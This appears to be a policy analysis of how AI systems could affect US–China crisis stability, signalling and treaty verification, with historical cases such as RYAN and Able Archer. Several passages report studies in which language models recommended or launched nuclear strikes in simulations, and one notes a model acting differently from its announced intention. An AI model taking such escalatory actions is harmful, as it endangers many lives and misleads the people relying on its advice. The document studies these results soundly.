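| Qwen3-235B | China | 15.5% | 52.4% | 37% |

On average, the American models chose a nuclear threat or strike 12.0% of the time and the Chinese models 16.8%. But the Chinese models range from 8.3% to 22.9%, a spread three times as wide as the gap between the two averages. Of the 35 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, eight produce a gap at least as large as the one between the two countries, so the gap could easily be due to chance. On arms control, the national averages are almost the same, at 53.5% and 54.5%, while the spread within each country is at least 25 points. Jensen and colleagues decline to attribute the differences to where the developers are based, since the least escalatory model, ERNIE, is also Chinese.

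Changing which country the models advised had a much larger effect. Across all eight models, the rate of nuclear threats and strikes was 31% when they advised North Korea and just under 10% when they advised the United States. This gap may reflect differences in states' nuclear doctrines rather than bias. In a sample of the models' explanations, a quarter of those for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

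Each model's answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek this happened on 42% of the questions, and those questions produced 78% of its nuclear answers. Much of DeepSeek's apparent tendency to recommend nuclear options is therefore inconsistency. A ministry that asked it the same question twice could get very different recommendations.

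All these results come from models that are no longer the newest. The commercial models in the 2025 benchmark were tested in December 2024 and are now several generations old. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba had already released successors to their models in the nuclear benchmark before its testing began in July 2026. No published crisis experiment appears to cover the leading models of December 2026.

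### Instructions, settings and language

A user can change a model's behaviour without changing the model. Elbaum and Panter (2025) showed this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using a wargame in which one small French model, Mistral 7B, played eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran the game ten times for each treatment.

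They first varied the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The average escalation score fell from 6.37 at a temperature of 1 to 3.96 at 0.5 and 3.33 at 0.01, a total reduction of 48%. They then returned to the original temperature and added fewer than 50 words asking the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting. This cut the score by 57%, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. A prompt about balancing objectives against risk cut the score by 28%, and a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

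Larger models may respond less strongly, or differently. Elbaum and Panter deliberately chose a model with little safety training, and they did not measure whether the eight countries achieved their aims. A lower escalation score also doesn't necessarily mean a better assessment, since a model told to look for ways to de-escalate could play down a real threat. Still, two ministries using the same model with different standing instructions could receive quite different advice.

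The language a model reasons in can also matter. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a game in which only their own side had nuclear weapons and the opponent could not retaliate. Each model played the last round of a fixed history 30 times per scenario, in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. In another test, in which the nuclear side was already winning, the question stayed in English but the instructions told the model which language to reason in. It launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese.

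GPT-5.2, the French Mistral Large 3, and the Chinese Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 nearly always launched, so language had almost no effect on their decisions. Here too, behaviour did not divide by country. A model's rate of nuclear use also means little without a description of how the question was asked. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs in every language and scenario, yet it chose nuclear use in less than 0.01% of its answers in the CSIS benchmark. The game's prompt described an academic exercise and a leadership that expected to win, and it did not mention civilians.

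Two governments using the same model might get different answers just because their analysts work in different languages. However, Touchent did not test Chinese, the language that matters most for comparing Washington and Beijing.

### Political slant

Slant can affect how a model describes events even when nobody asks it for advice. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared the moral judgements in popular models' descriptions of prominent political figures, written in the six official languages of the United Nations. The judgements differed between models from different parts of the world, between models from the same country, and between languages when the same model answered. American models were divided over progressive values, and Chinese models between those aimed at international users and those aimed at domestic ones.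 Slant therefore varies by company as well as by country.

Two studies of Chinese models suggest that the language of the prompt is the main influence on how slanted the answers are. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) compared models that process both images and text. About 16% of answers to Chinese prompts followed the Chinese state's framing, compared with 6% of answers to English prompts. Every model showed this shift, and its size was similar regardless of the model's country of origin. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that DeepSeek gave half as many anti-American answers in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong as in the simplified characters used on the mainland, and almost none in English. In simplified Chinese, the slant was concentrated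 in questions about international relations and domestic politics, which are the subjects an intelligence service would ask about. Both studies used American models to judge which answers were slanted, and those models may have slants of their own.

Other evidence suggests that models' outlooks don't divide simply by country. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two standard surveys of moral and social values. All twenty answered more like American people than like Chinese people, and prompting them in Chinese changed this only slightly. *PowerBench* (2026) measured how often 24 models refused requests that would shift power from one party to another. Its researchers expected bias between the United States and China to depend on the developer's country, but models from both countries were biased in the same direction. When a request would reduce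 American power, the models tended to be biased against the United States, mostly because they were least likely to refuse requests with American targets.

Much of this slant concerns praise and blame, which rivals do not have to agree on. It undermines a common factual picture when it changes which facts reach the reader. For example, a model's English summary of a border clash might begin with a patrol crossing the line, while its Chinese summary begins with a shot fired before the crossing. Both statements could be true, but the two countries' leaders would learn different things. These studies have not measured how often this happens.

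### Predicting what a rival will do

The CSIS benchmarks provide little evidence about how models judge facts, because their scenarios supply the facts. A model given a scenario in which an enemy has destroyed half of a country's arsenal chooses only what to do next. Nor can a model's estimate of the facts be inferred from its recommendation alone. Two models could agree on the chance that a cargo ship is carrying weapons and still disagree about boarding it, like two commands with different alert thresholds. They could also both recommend boarding despite quite different estimates of that chance.

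Predictions come closer to what a common factual picture requires, because events can prove them wrong. In the simulations in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three American models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. Both sides moved at the same time.

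Payne placed the actions on a ladder on which major conventional operations score 80, nuclear posturing 175, tactical nuclear use 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. In the nine games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts of its opponents' actions were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 149. A model that is off by 97 points could mistake nuclear posturing for a major conventional operation. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 43 points and Gemini overestimated it by 55, while Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out.

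These forecasts were least accurate when a model's behaviour changed. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost all four it played against other models. In the games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight, while its opponents kept forecasting restraint. On the last turn of one game, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which a random accident in the simulation then escalated to full nuclear war.

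Payne deliberately gave the two sides different evidence about accidents, since only the side that had one knew its move was unintended. But the models also drew different conclusions from records they both had. Claude usually did what it had announced at low levels of escalation and went further than it had announced at higher ones, which Payne interprets as a strategy. GPT-5.2 attributed the pattern to "poor self-calibration". Both models come from the same country, and the experiment included no Chinese model. It also had too few games to rank the three models reliably as forecasters.

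*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), a study of the 2026 Iran war, comes closest to testing a difference in model alone. Li, Li and Zhou considered the war useful because it began after the models' training had ended, so the models could not have learned the outcomes from their training data. The researchers picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions with outcomes they could later check. At each moment, they gave every model the same file of news reports published up to then and asked for an analysis and a probability. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

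The models agreed on a good deal, and none expected a traditional world war at any of the 11 moments. Li and colleagues found that the models were more reliable on economics and logistics, such as the effect of attacks on shipping, than on politics with many actors. They also found that Claude and GPT-5.4 tended to list drivers and constraints while Gemini and Qwen wrote broader narratives, but these differences in style rarely led to radically different judgements.

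When the models disagreed, they had given different weight to the same reports. On 27 February the file described both a huge American military build-up and progress in talks with Iran. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave more weight to the talks and rated it more likely that Washington would put sanctions or diplomacy before force. Claude rated this as substantially less likely, on the grounds that the build-up had created its own momentum. The strikes began the next day. Later, after missiles flew towards British bases on Cyprus, Gemini rated Britain's direct involvement as moderately to highly likely, citing politicians' demands for it. Claude and GPT-5.4 gave more weight to Britain's decision to stay out of the first strikes and its lack of warships in the Gulf.

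Most of the disagreements that Li and colleagues describe are between American models. One good prediction about the strikes is not enough to show that Claude is the better forecaster, and the study relies mainly on the researchers' own reading of the responses. The file came from international news organisations, and the researchers name no Chinese or Iranian outlet among them. Most importantly, the questions were about what would happen next, while a government checking a rival's account needs to know what has already happened.

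### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given American and Chinese systems the same evidence file and compared their findings of fact, but some papers include parts of such a test. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) presents models with rival national positions on historical events, such as the 1969 fighting between China and the Soviet Union over Zhenbao (or Damansky) Island. In some runs it substitutes the participants, which can show whether a model is responding to the argument or to the country's name. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tests small Korean, Chinese, Japanese and American models separately on factual questions and international disputes. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) controls the evidence, using Chinese and English documents that sometimes agree and are sometimes correct in only one of the two languages.

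A direct experiment could combine these methods by giving the models a file about the cargo ship that turns towards Iran. The file might contain a transponder track, a cargo list, two photographs, an intercepted conversation and news reports in both languages. The organisers would need to stage or invent the voyage so that they knew the truth about it. A famous case such as the *Yinhe* would not work, because its outcome is probably in the models' training data.

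The questions would be about facts, such as where the ship was at noon, whether the crates in the photograph match the cargo list, and whether the news report is independent of the intercept or a leak of it. The model would give a probability for each answer and name the documents it relied on, or reply that the evidence was insufficient. The organisers would run several models from each country repeatedly, in both languages, and repeat the test with the countries' names swapped.

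Interpreting the result requires repeated runs and several models per country. Suppose a model contradicts its own earlier answer on 10% of the questions, and two models from the same country contradict each other on 20%. If an American and a Chinese model disagree on 22%, nationality adds almost nothing to the disagreement. If they disagree on 45%, it adds about 25 points, and the language runs would show how much of that disappears when both models work in the same language. Comparing the answers with the truth would reveal mistakes that every model makes.

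The organisers should ask what the government ought to do only after they have asked the factual questions. If two models give the same answer about the cargo but different answers about boarding the ship, the cause is how they weigh the risks. If they give different answers about the cargo, the documents they cited should show where the difference arose. A first version could use public models, but it would not capture the effects of each military's secret training data or of the analysts who check the output.

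## Could AI analysis make a rival's signals harder to read?

A government that moves troops or recalls an ambassador during a crisis is often trying to tell its rival something. It chooses the action based on how it expects the rival to interpret it. That interpretation is harder to predict if an AI system the sender has never seen analyzes the action first.

### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence states use to judge each other into signals and indices. A *signal* gets its meaning from an understanding between sender and receiver, as when a diplomatic note calls a situation "grave". A lying government can send the same note as easily as an honest one. An *index* is evidence that the receiver believes is tied so closely to the other side's abilities or intentions that it would be hard to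 fake. When CIA analysts studied the Brasstacks exercise in 1986, Pakistan's expressions of alarm were signals, and the absence of Indian fuel dumps was an index, which the analysts trusted.

An index stops working if the sender learns that the receiver relies on it and can easily fake it. So both signals and indices depend on what each side knows about how the other interprets its behavior. Diplomats and intelligence officers learn some of this over a career, though not reliably. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual based on more than 15 years of simulations and talks with Chinese participants, describes both sides missing signals or interpreting them as catastrophic. It also warns that Americans may read too much into a slow reply from Beijing, when the Chinese leadership may not have agreed on a position yet.

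An AI system could make that misreading routinely. If a model has learned that slow replies often precede trouble, it will treat the delay as evidence of hostility, even though nobody in Beijing meant anything by it. It could also miss a real signal. Suppose a general moves four brigades towards the border but conspicuously leaves the bridging equipment behind, to show that they will not cross the river. A system that only counts vehicles would record the brigades without registering that the bridging equipment was missing.

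### How a precaution can look like an attack

Suppose one state disperses its troops from their barracks so that a surprise strike would not catch them all together. It has no plan to attack. Before the dispersal, its rival puts the chance of an attack at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. The rival's model updates those odds by multiplying them by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier a dispersal is when an attack is coming than when none is:

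new odds = old odds × P(dispersal | attack) / P(dispersal | no attack).

The model uses a ratio of 9, so the odds of an attack become 1 to 1 and the chance rises to 50%. The sender assumes a ratio of 1.5, which gives odds of 1 to 6, so it expects its rival to estimate the chance of an attack at 14%.

Both ratios could come from careful work. The model's training records might show that troops dispersed before 90% of attacks and in 10% of quiet periods, which gives a ratio of 9. But the sender knows that its troops disperse in 60% of quiet periods, because of drills that foreign analysts did not log, and this gives a ratio of 1.5. A list of past drills might help, but exchanging photographs of the empty barracks would not, because the two governments already agree that the troops have left.

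The sender can then misread the receiver. Because the receiver now sees a 50% chance of attack, it puts its own forces on alert. The sender thinks the receiver's estimate is only 14%, and that a government so little worried would hardly ever go on alert unless it was planning something itself. If the sender also started from 10% and treats the alert as nine times more likely before an attack, its own estimate rises to 50%. Each government now sees an even chance that the other will attack, though neither intends to.

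### The KGB's warning programme

The Soviet Union tried to automate part of this kind of judgement more than forty years ago. In 1981 its intelligence services went on alert for American preparations for a surprise nuclear attack and began a collection programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. The Soviet fear was probably genuine, according to a historical study by the CIA (1997), although some Western observers dismissed it as propaganda.

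*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes a computer model at the centre of the programme. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves.

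The model turned all this into one number. It fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The programme's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, and preferred 70. By 1984 the score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

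This score measured relative strength, not whether the Americans were preparing to attack. KGB analysts linked the two by assuming that a sufficiently superior United States might strike. A weak Soviet economy could therefore push the score towards the danger line without any change in American behaviour. The Advisory Board suspected that a numerical answer appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. But it could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo, the committee at the top of the Communist Party, and it found no link between the model and military plans.

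RYAN also depended on reports from KGB officers abroad. In February 1983 headquarters told its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks on preparations for an attack, even if they had nothing new. Moscow wanted to know about movements of gold on Wall Street, blood donor campaigns and, later, activity at slaughterhouses. The London officers working on RYAN did not believe that an attack was imminent, but they sent what Moscow asked for. In March 1984 the station sent a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Headquarters praised a report on a local blood drive as especially interesting.

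The Advisory Board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports worried them further. Suppose, for example, that a station sends ten clues, each only 1.3 times likelier before an attack than in peacetime. If headquarters treats the clues as independent, its estimate of the chance of attack rises from 10% to about 60%. A station told to look only for signs of war will sooner or later find ten such clues.

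### Did the Soviet Union nearly go to war over Able Archer?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. That year it tested new procedures, and in the scenario its forces went from normal readiness to a general alert. According to the Advisory Board, the Soviet military responded by flying nuclear weapons from storage to combat units by helicopter, keeping some aircraft at 30 minutes' readiness and suspending nearly all other flights for a week. The Board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found it hard to judge how worried they were. It concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger".

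In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Miles argues that there was no such crisis. Drawing on East German, Czechoslovak and other archives, he describes RYAN in 1983 as a research project whose managers were still debating what to count and did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. The East German military knew the exercise's script beforehand, and East Germany's best spy at NATO reported no preparations for war. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic business. Miles dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, the day the script turned to nuclear weapons. The Advisory Board says only that the alert had apparently ended by 11 November.

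Miles also points to a false alarm six weeks earlier, when a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the warning at once, and the General Staff accepted his decision. Officers who seriously expected an American attack would probably have hesitated.

The argument continued. In *Apocalypse Averted*, Kaplan (2021) read newly declassified documents as showing that the two countries had come closer to nuclear war than historians knew. A month later, Miles (2021) published *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*.

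Miles has the better case on whether the Soviet leaders came close to launching a strike. A leadership that feared an attack under cover of the exercise would be unlikely to relax on the very day the exercise entered its nuclear phase. His evidence has gaps, since the KGB's archives remain largely closed and retired officials have reasons to deny that they panicked. The Advisory Board relied on Western intelligence, and its account of the London station probably draws heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who spied for Britain. Miles rejects Gordievsky's claims about Able Archer.

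The two accounts of RYAN may also describe different parts of it. The KGB could have been running a model of the balance of power while the wider warning system was still unfinished. The newspaper cable and the blood drive, which date from 1984, show a reporting system making weak evidence look strong, whether or not there was a near-war and whether or not the Politburo believed the results.

American analysts had trouble reading the Soviet alert as well. In two 1984 intelligence estimates, they firmly concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war, and they treated the leaders' statements to the contrary as propaganda. The Advisory Board thought this conclusion was far too certain, but Miles thinks it was right. People have therefore interpreted the same aircraft on runways both as a sign of real fear and as a fairly routine response to a large exercise. The Board wanted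 analysts to give the president each main interpretation, with its probability and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. That format would be sensible for AI assessments too.

### Speed, lost doubts and forgeries

During Able Archer, the American officers in charge saw signs of the Soviet alert and did nothing. The Advisory Board thought this was the right decision, though the officers acted on instinct rather than guidance. Faster analysis makes such restraint harder. If the government that dispersed its troops needs six hours to get an explanation to its rival, and the rival's system recommends an alert after ten minutes, the explanation will arrive too late. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that direct communication and decision times measured in hours helped keep the Cold War's proxy conflicts from drawing the great powers into war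 with each other. They expect AI to shorten those times.

Human checks may also get shorter. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, cites testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that produced lists of targets in Gaza. The officers said a human check sometimes took as little as 20 seconds, though their account remains largely unverified. Catching a misread signal takes longer than that, because someone has to think of an innocent explanation and then look for evidence of it.

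Doubts can also be lost as reports pass up to senior officials. The London cable reached Moscow with no mention that its source was a newspaper. The false report on the Chinese cargo ship in 2026 similarly looked like finished intelligence. A language model that summarises the troop dispersal as "consistent with preparations for an attack" may leave out that it is also consistent with a drill. The Quincy Institute warns that AI can create false confidence in "data-driven" assessments and a bias towards threats over de-escalation.

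Forged images and recordings can also make a rival's signals harder to read. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, several Indian news outlets reported that Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, had admitted the loss of two fighter jets. They relied on a circulating video, which someone had made by altering footage of an old press conference with AI. In the same weeks, replies to users from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, misidentified genuine old footage of Khartoum airport as a missile strike on a Pakistani air base. Neither mistake is known to have changed a decision by either government.

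A forgery can do damage even if it fools no one in government. In a workshop on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, Chivvis and Kavanagh considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president (*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, 2024). They thought the video could immediately put pressure on Congress for a tougher response, and that proof that it was fake might come too late to calm the public.

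Forgeries also weaken genuine evidence. Suppose a video of an event would appear 90% of the time if the event had happened, and a forged version would appear 1% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then 90, and the video raises a 10% belief that the event happened to 91%. If forgeries appear 30% of the time, the ratio falls to 3 and the same video raises the belief to only 25%. In Jervis's terms, video used to be a fairly good index, and easy forgery turns it into a signal that anyone can send. Publishing footage is then no longer enough for a government to prove it has pulled its troops back.

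States may also try to fool a rival's system directly. In 2023 Russia began laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. An American military official later said that the tyres can stop image-recognition software from identifying the aircraft. Hiding bombers from missiles in this way also makes it harder for an analyst to count them and confirm that they have not moved.

Deception can frighten a rival more than the deceiver intended. The Advisory Board quotes the FBI's observation that American agencies had sometimes used double agents to pass the Soviets material about military programmes and strategies. Moscow could have read some of it as evidence that the United States meant to strike first. If a government plants false data to look stronger to a rival's AI system, the system may also overestimate the risk that the government will attack.

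Finally, the receiver may not know whether a person or a machine chose the action it is trying to read. Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts found China's intentions much harder to interpret when intelligence suggested that Beijing had taken humans out of part of its decision-making. A reckless move might be either deliberate or the result of a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh also cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which a rival's weapon killed Americans by accident. Participants were more willing to retaliate if the weapon used AI than if only a human operator was involved.

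### How AI could make signals clearer

Software that searched satellite images for armoured vehicles might have let India find the missing Pakistani division in 1987 without American help. Better detection makes indices more useful, because a government that really pulls its forces back can expect its rival to notice. The Quincy Institute also credits AI with processing more information, reducing human error and giving faster warnings. Faster warnings can give leaders more time to think.

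CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that because wars and serious crises are rare, a model trained on the historical record should treat them as rare and not readily predict that one is about to start. If the model in the worked example started from a 1% chance of attack instead of 10%, the same dispersal with the same ratio of 9 would raise its estimate to 8% instead of 50%. But because wars are rare, the model also has few cases from which to learn the ratio. Designers who fear missing an attack might also set a high starting estimate, as a KGB convinced of American hostility surely would have.

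Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop gives some reason to doubt that AI always speeds things up. They offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military options and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately asked how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people in the room. Officials would also have more material to check because of the AI system, and more to authenticate because of possible deepfakes. The United States could lose the initiative while this was being done, but in the example of the dispersed troops, the delay would give the explanation time to arrive.

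An assistant could also challenge a group's assumptions by proposing explanations that nobody had raised. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* makes a related argument, that AI is valuable for mapping many plausible paths of escalation rather than predicting one. If a rival moved troops for unclear reasons, those paths could include ones in which it was only protecting itself. But officials might defer to the assistant instead of arguing with it. One of the Carnegie experts compared having an AI system in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. The workshop was a single discussion of a hypothetical crisis, with no comparison group, so it can suggest how AI might slow decisions but not how often it would.

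### What happened when people played the crisis

In early 2023, CSIS ran two tabletop games with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with the rival Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups. Both got the same briefing, except that one group knew how advanced Purple's AI was and the other did not. The players then chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.

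CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups' strategies in the opening crisis. More than 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, and no player relied on military options alone. CSIS concluded that AI "does not pose risks on its own", which is more than the games can support. With groups of about 15, the share of players choosing a given option would have to differ by roughly 35 percentage points to be significant, so the games could easily have missed a moderate effect. The games varied what players knew about the rival's AI, but did not test what happens when players rely on AI themselves.

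The players' discussions are more informative than the vote counts because, as War on the Rocks notes, much of a wargame's value lies in how players reach their decisions. In the CSIS game, the experienced officials who knew about Purple's AI wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region, but worried that Purple's automated warning systems could not tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. They expected direct communication to reduce that risk. The officials who did not know about the AI made more diplomatic approaches and wanted both sides to understand each other's AI capabilities.

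They could not find out whether their worry was justified, because CSIS had scripted Purple to escalate regardless of how it read Green's signals.

Other games with experts were designed to answer different questions. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared human players with language models in a fictional US–China crisis, where players advised the president and set the rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) pitted NATO defence attachés against an AI-played opponent in a fictional Arctic crisis to test whether an off-the-shelf system could imitate a state convincingly. In Payne's simulations, models played both sides. Rautenbach remarks that much of what people "know" about AI and nuclear risk rests on theory and historical analogy, and the same applies to what they "know" about AI and signals.

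A more direct test would give each of two human teams its own AI analyst and let both teams choose their moves freely. Before each move, the sending team would write down the probability of an attack that it expected its rival to infer, and the rival would then record its actual estimate. In the worked example, those figures would be 14% and 50%. If other teams played the same crisis without AI, the organisers could see whether AI had widened or narrowed the gap between the two estimates.

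## Could AI analysis make treaties harder to verify?

Verifying a treaty allows more time than interpreting events in a crisis. A government that sees something odd at a missile base can usually take weeks to study it, order more photographs and ask its rival for an explanation. This gives people time to catch an AI system's mistakes, provided the two governments still have a way to ask. The United States and Russia lost their main way to ask about long-range nuclear weapons when the New START treaty expired in February 2026.

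### From declaration to judgement

Verification usually has five steps. One state declares what it has. The other observes, suspects a breach and demands an explanation. Its leaders then make a political judgement about whether the first state is keeping the treaty and what to do if it isn't.

New START, signed in 2010, had procedures for most of this. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. According to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), the two sides backed these totals with declarations, exchanging data twice a year and notifying each other when a weapon changed base or status. Missiles, bombers and other items under the treaty carried unique identifier tags.

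Under New START, each side could monitor the other with satellites and up to 18 inspections a year. On ten of these, inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the warheads as long as their number was still evident. Inspectors therefore counted the bumps under the cover. Inspections had gaps because the host had an hour to lock down a base after the inspectors named it, and Russia often used that hour to drive its mobile launchers out.

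An observation seldom proves a breach by itself. If a photograph shows ten mobile launchers at a base where Russia has declared nine, the tenth could be a violation, a training vehicle, or a launcher whose transfer notice is late. Under New START, the United States could have raised the discrepancy in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, calls "all-important" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Morić and Korda think that refusing to explain a discrepancy is a better sign of cheating than anything inspectors find, because inspections rarely uncover a violation directly.

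Two AI systems analyzing the same photograph could produce different results on whether it shows a tenth vehicle, or whether that vehicle is a launcher. Neither system could determine from the photograph whether a notice was late.

### What the software can find

AI has entered verification mainly at the observation step, where it searches satellite images for changes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material for peaceful purposes, already uses it this way. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes how the agency applies machine learning to satellite images and scientific publications to check that states have declared all their nuclear activities. It also warns about biased training data and faked satellite images. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*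 (2026) lists AI among six strategic initiatives, and the agency is still looking for the best ways to use it. The IAEA has one advantage over New START because a single body analyses the evidence for all its members, whereas American and Russian analysts each worked for their own government.

Software can also estimate when a site changed. *Adaptive Block-Based Change-Point Detection for Sparse Spatially Clustered Data* (2025) applies a statistical method to images of Natanz, where Iran has been building an underground centrifuge plant. Sharp photographs of the construction are infrequent, so the method searches coarser but more regular images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites for the dates when new work began. It can only detect work on the surface, so governments still have to infer what Iran is doing underground, and two governments could reach different conclusions from the same dates.

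The best recent comparison of change-detection models is *A comprehensive and trustworthy benchmark of AI methods for change detection* (Tomanič, Baudhuin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained ten types of model on ten sets of paired images and scored how well each model's map of the changes overlapped with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. The best model averaged 0.79. It scored 0.94 on one set but only 0.61 on aerial photographs taken at an angle, which make the sides of buildings look like changes. Its average was 0.72 when the researchers trained it from scratch instead of starting from a model already trained to recognise everyday images. Two governments could therefore get different maps from the same design if they trained it differently. The images show subjects such as buildings, floods and farmland, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well the models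 would detect changes at missile bases.

In *MilChat*, Köksal and Alatan (2025) studied a task closer to treaty monitoring. They trained a small model to recognise air-defence missile sites and tested it on 203 images of such sites and 100 civilian ones. It found over 80% of the missile sites, and 98% of its alerts were correct. A much larger general model mentioned nothing military in 188 of the 203 missile-site images, although the researchers had only asked it to describe what it saw. Both models came from the same family, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL.

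The 98% figure would be much lower in a real search, because two-thirds of the test images showed missile sites. The published figures imply about three false alarms in the 100 civilian images. At the same error rates, a search of 1,000 places containing ten missile sites would produce about eight correct alerts and 30 false ones, so only about one alert in five would be right.

Detecting a change at a site also doesn't establish that a state has breached a treaty. In *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection*, Kashyap and Wasu (2026) used simple methods to judge whether pairs of images showed new building work. They were right about 83% of the time, compared with 64% for always answering "no change". They stress that even a perfect detector could not tell whether construction was permitted, because that depends on permits and zoning maps. Treaty verifiers would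 similarly need to compare detected changes with states' declarations.

Older verification tools often measured something that both sides could check. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built equipment to tell them apart by the neutrons they emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that trained experts can validate such measurements independently. The score from an AI change detector, however, depends on training images that the rival may never see. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the size of very small nuclear tests, acknowledges that the training of its models is the only part the verifying side fully controls. Two states could therefore draw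 different estimates from the same gamma-ray reading because their models differ.

### Two systems watching 1,000 sites

A hypothetical treaty covers 1,000 sites in several countries, and ten of the sites hold violations. Two rival members monitor every site, each with its own AI system. Each system detects 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 sites. The two systems' errors are independent.

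Both systems catch a given violation with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so they both catch about 8 of the ten. They both flag a given innocent site with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, which adds 2 or 3 of the 990 innocent sites. The two governments' lists therefore have about 11 sites in common.

The probability that exactly one system flags a given violation is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, which gives about 2 sites. For an innocent site the probability is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095, which gives about 94. The two governments therefore disagree about 96 sites, about nine times as many as they jointly suspect, and fewer than 2% of those 96 hold a violation. Each government has about 48 sites on its list that its rival considers innocent. A government that trusts its own system because the system catches 90% of violations may suspect its rival of protecting a violator.

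The table shows how these results change under other assumptions. In the stricter setting, a system flags only 1% of innocent sites but catches only 70% of violations.

| Assumption | Flagged by both | Flagged by only one | Violations that neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 11 (8 real) | 96 (2 real) | 0.1 |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 35 (9 real) | 48 (1 real) | 0.6 |
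| Independent errors, both on the stricter setting | 5 (all real) | 24 (4 real) | 0.9 |
| Identical models, only one on the stricter setting | 17 (7 real) | 42 (2 real) | 1.0 |
| Identical models, both on the original setting | 59 (9 real) | 0 | 1.0 |

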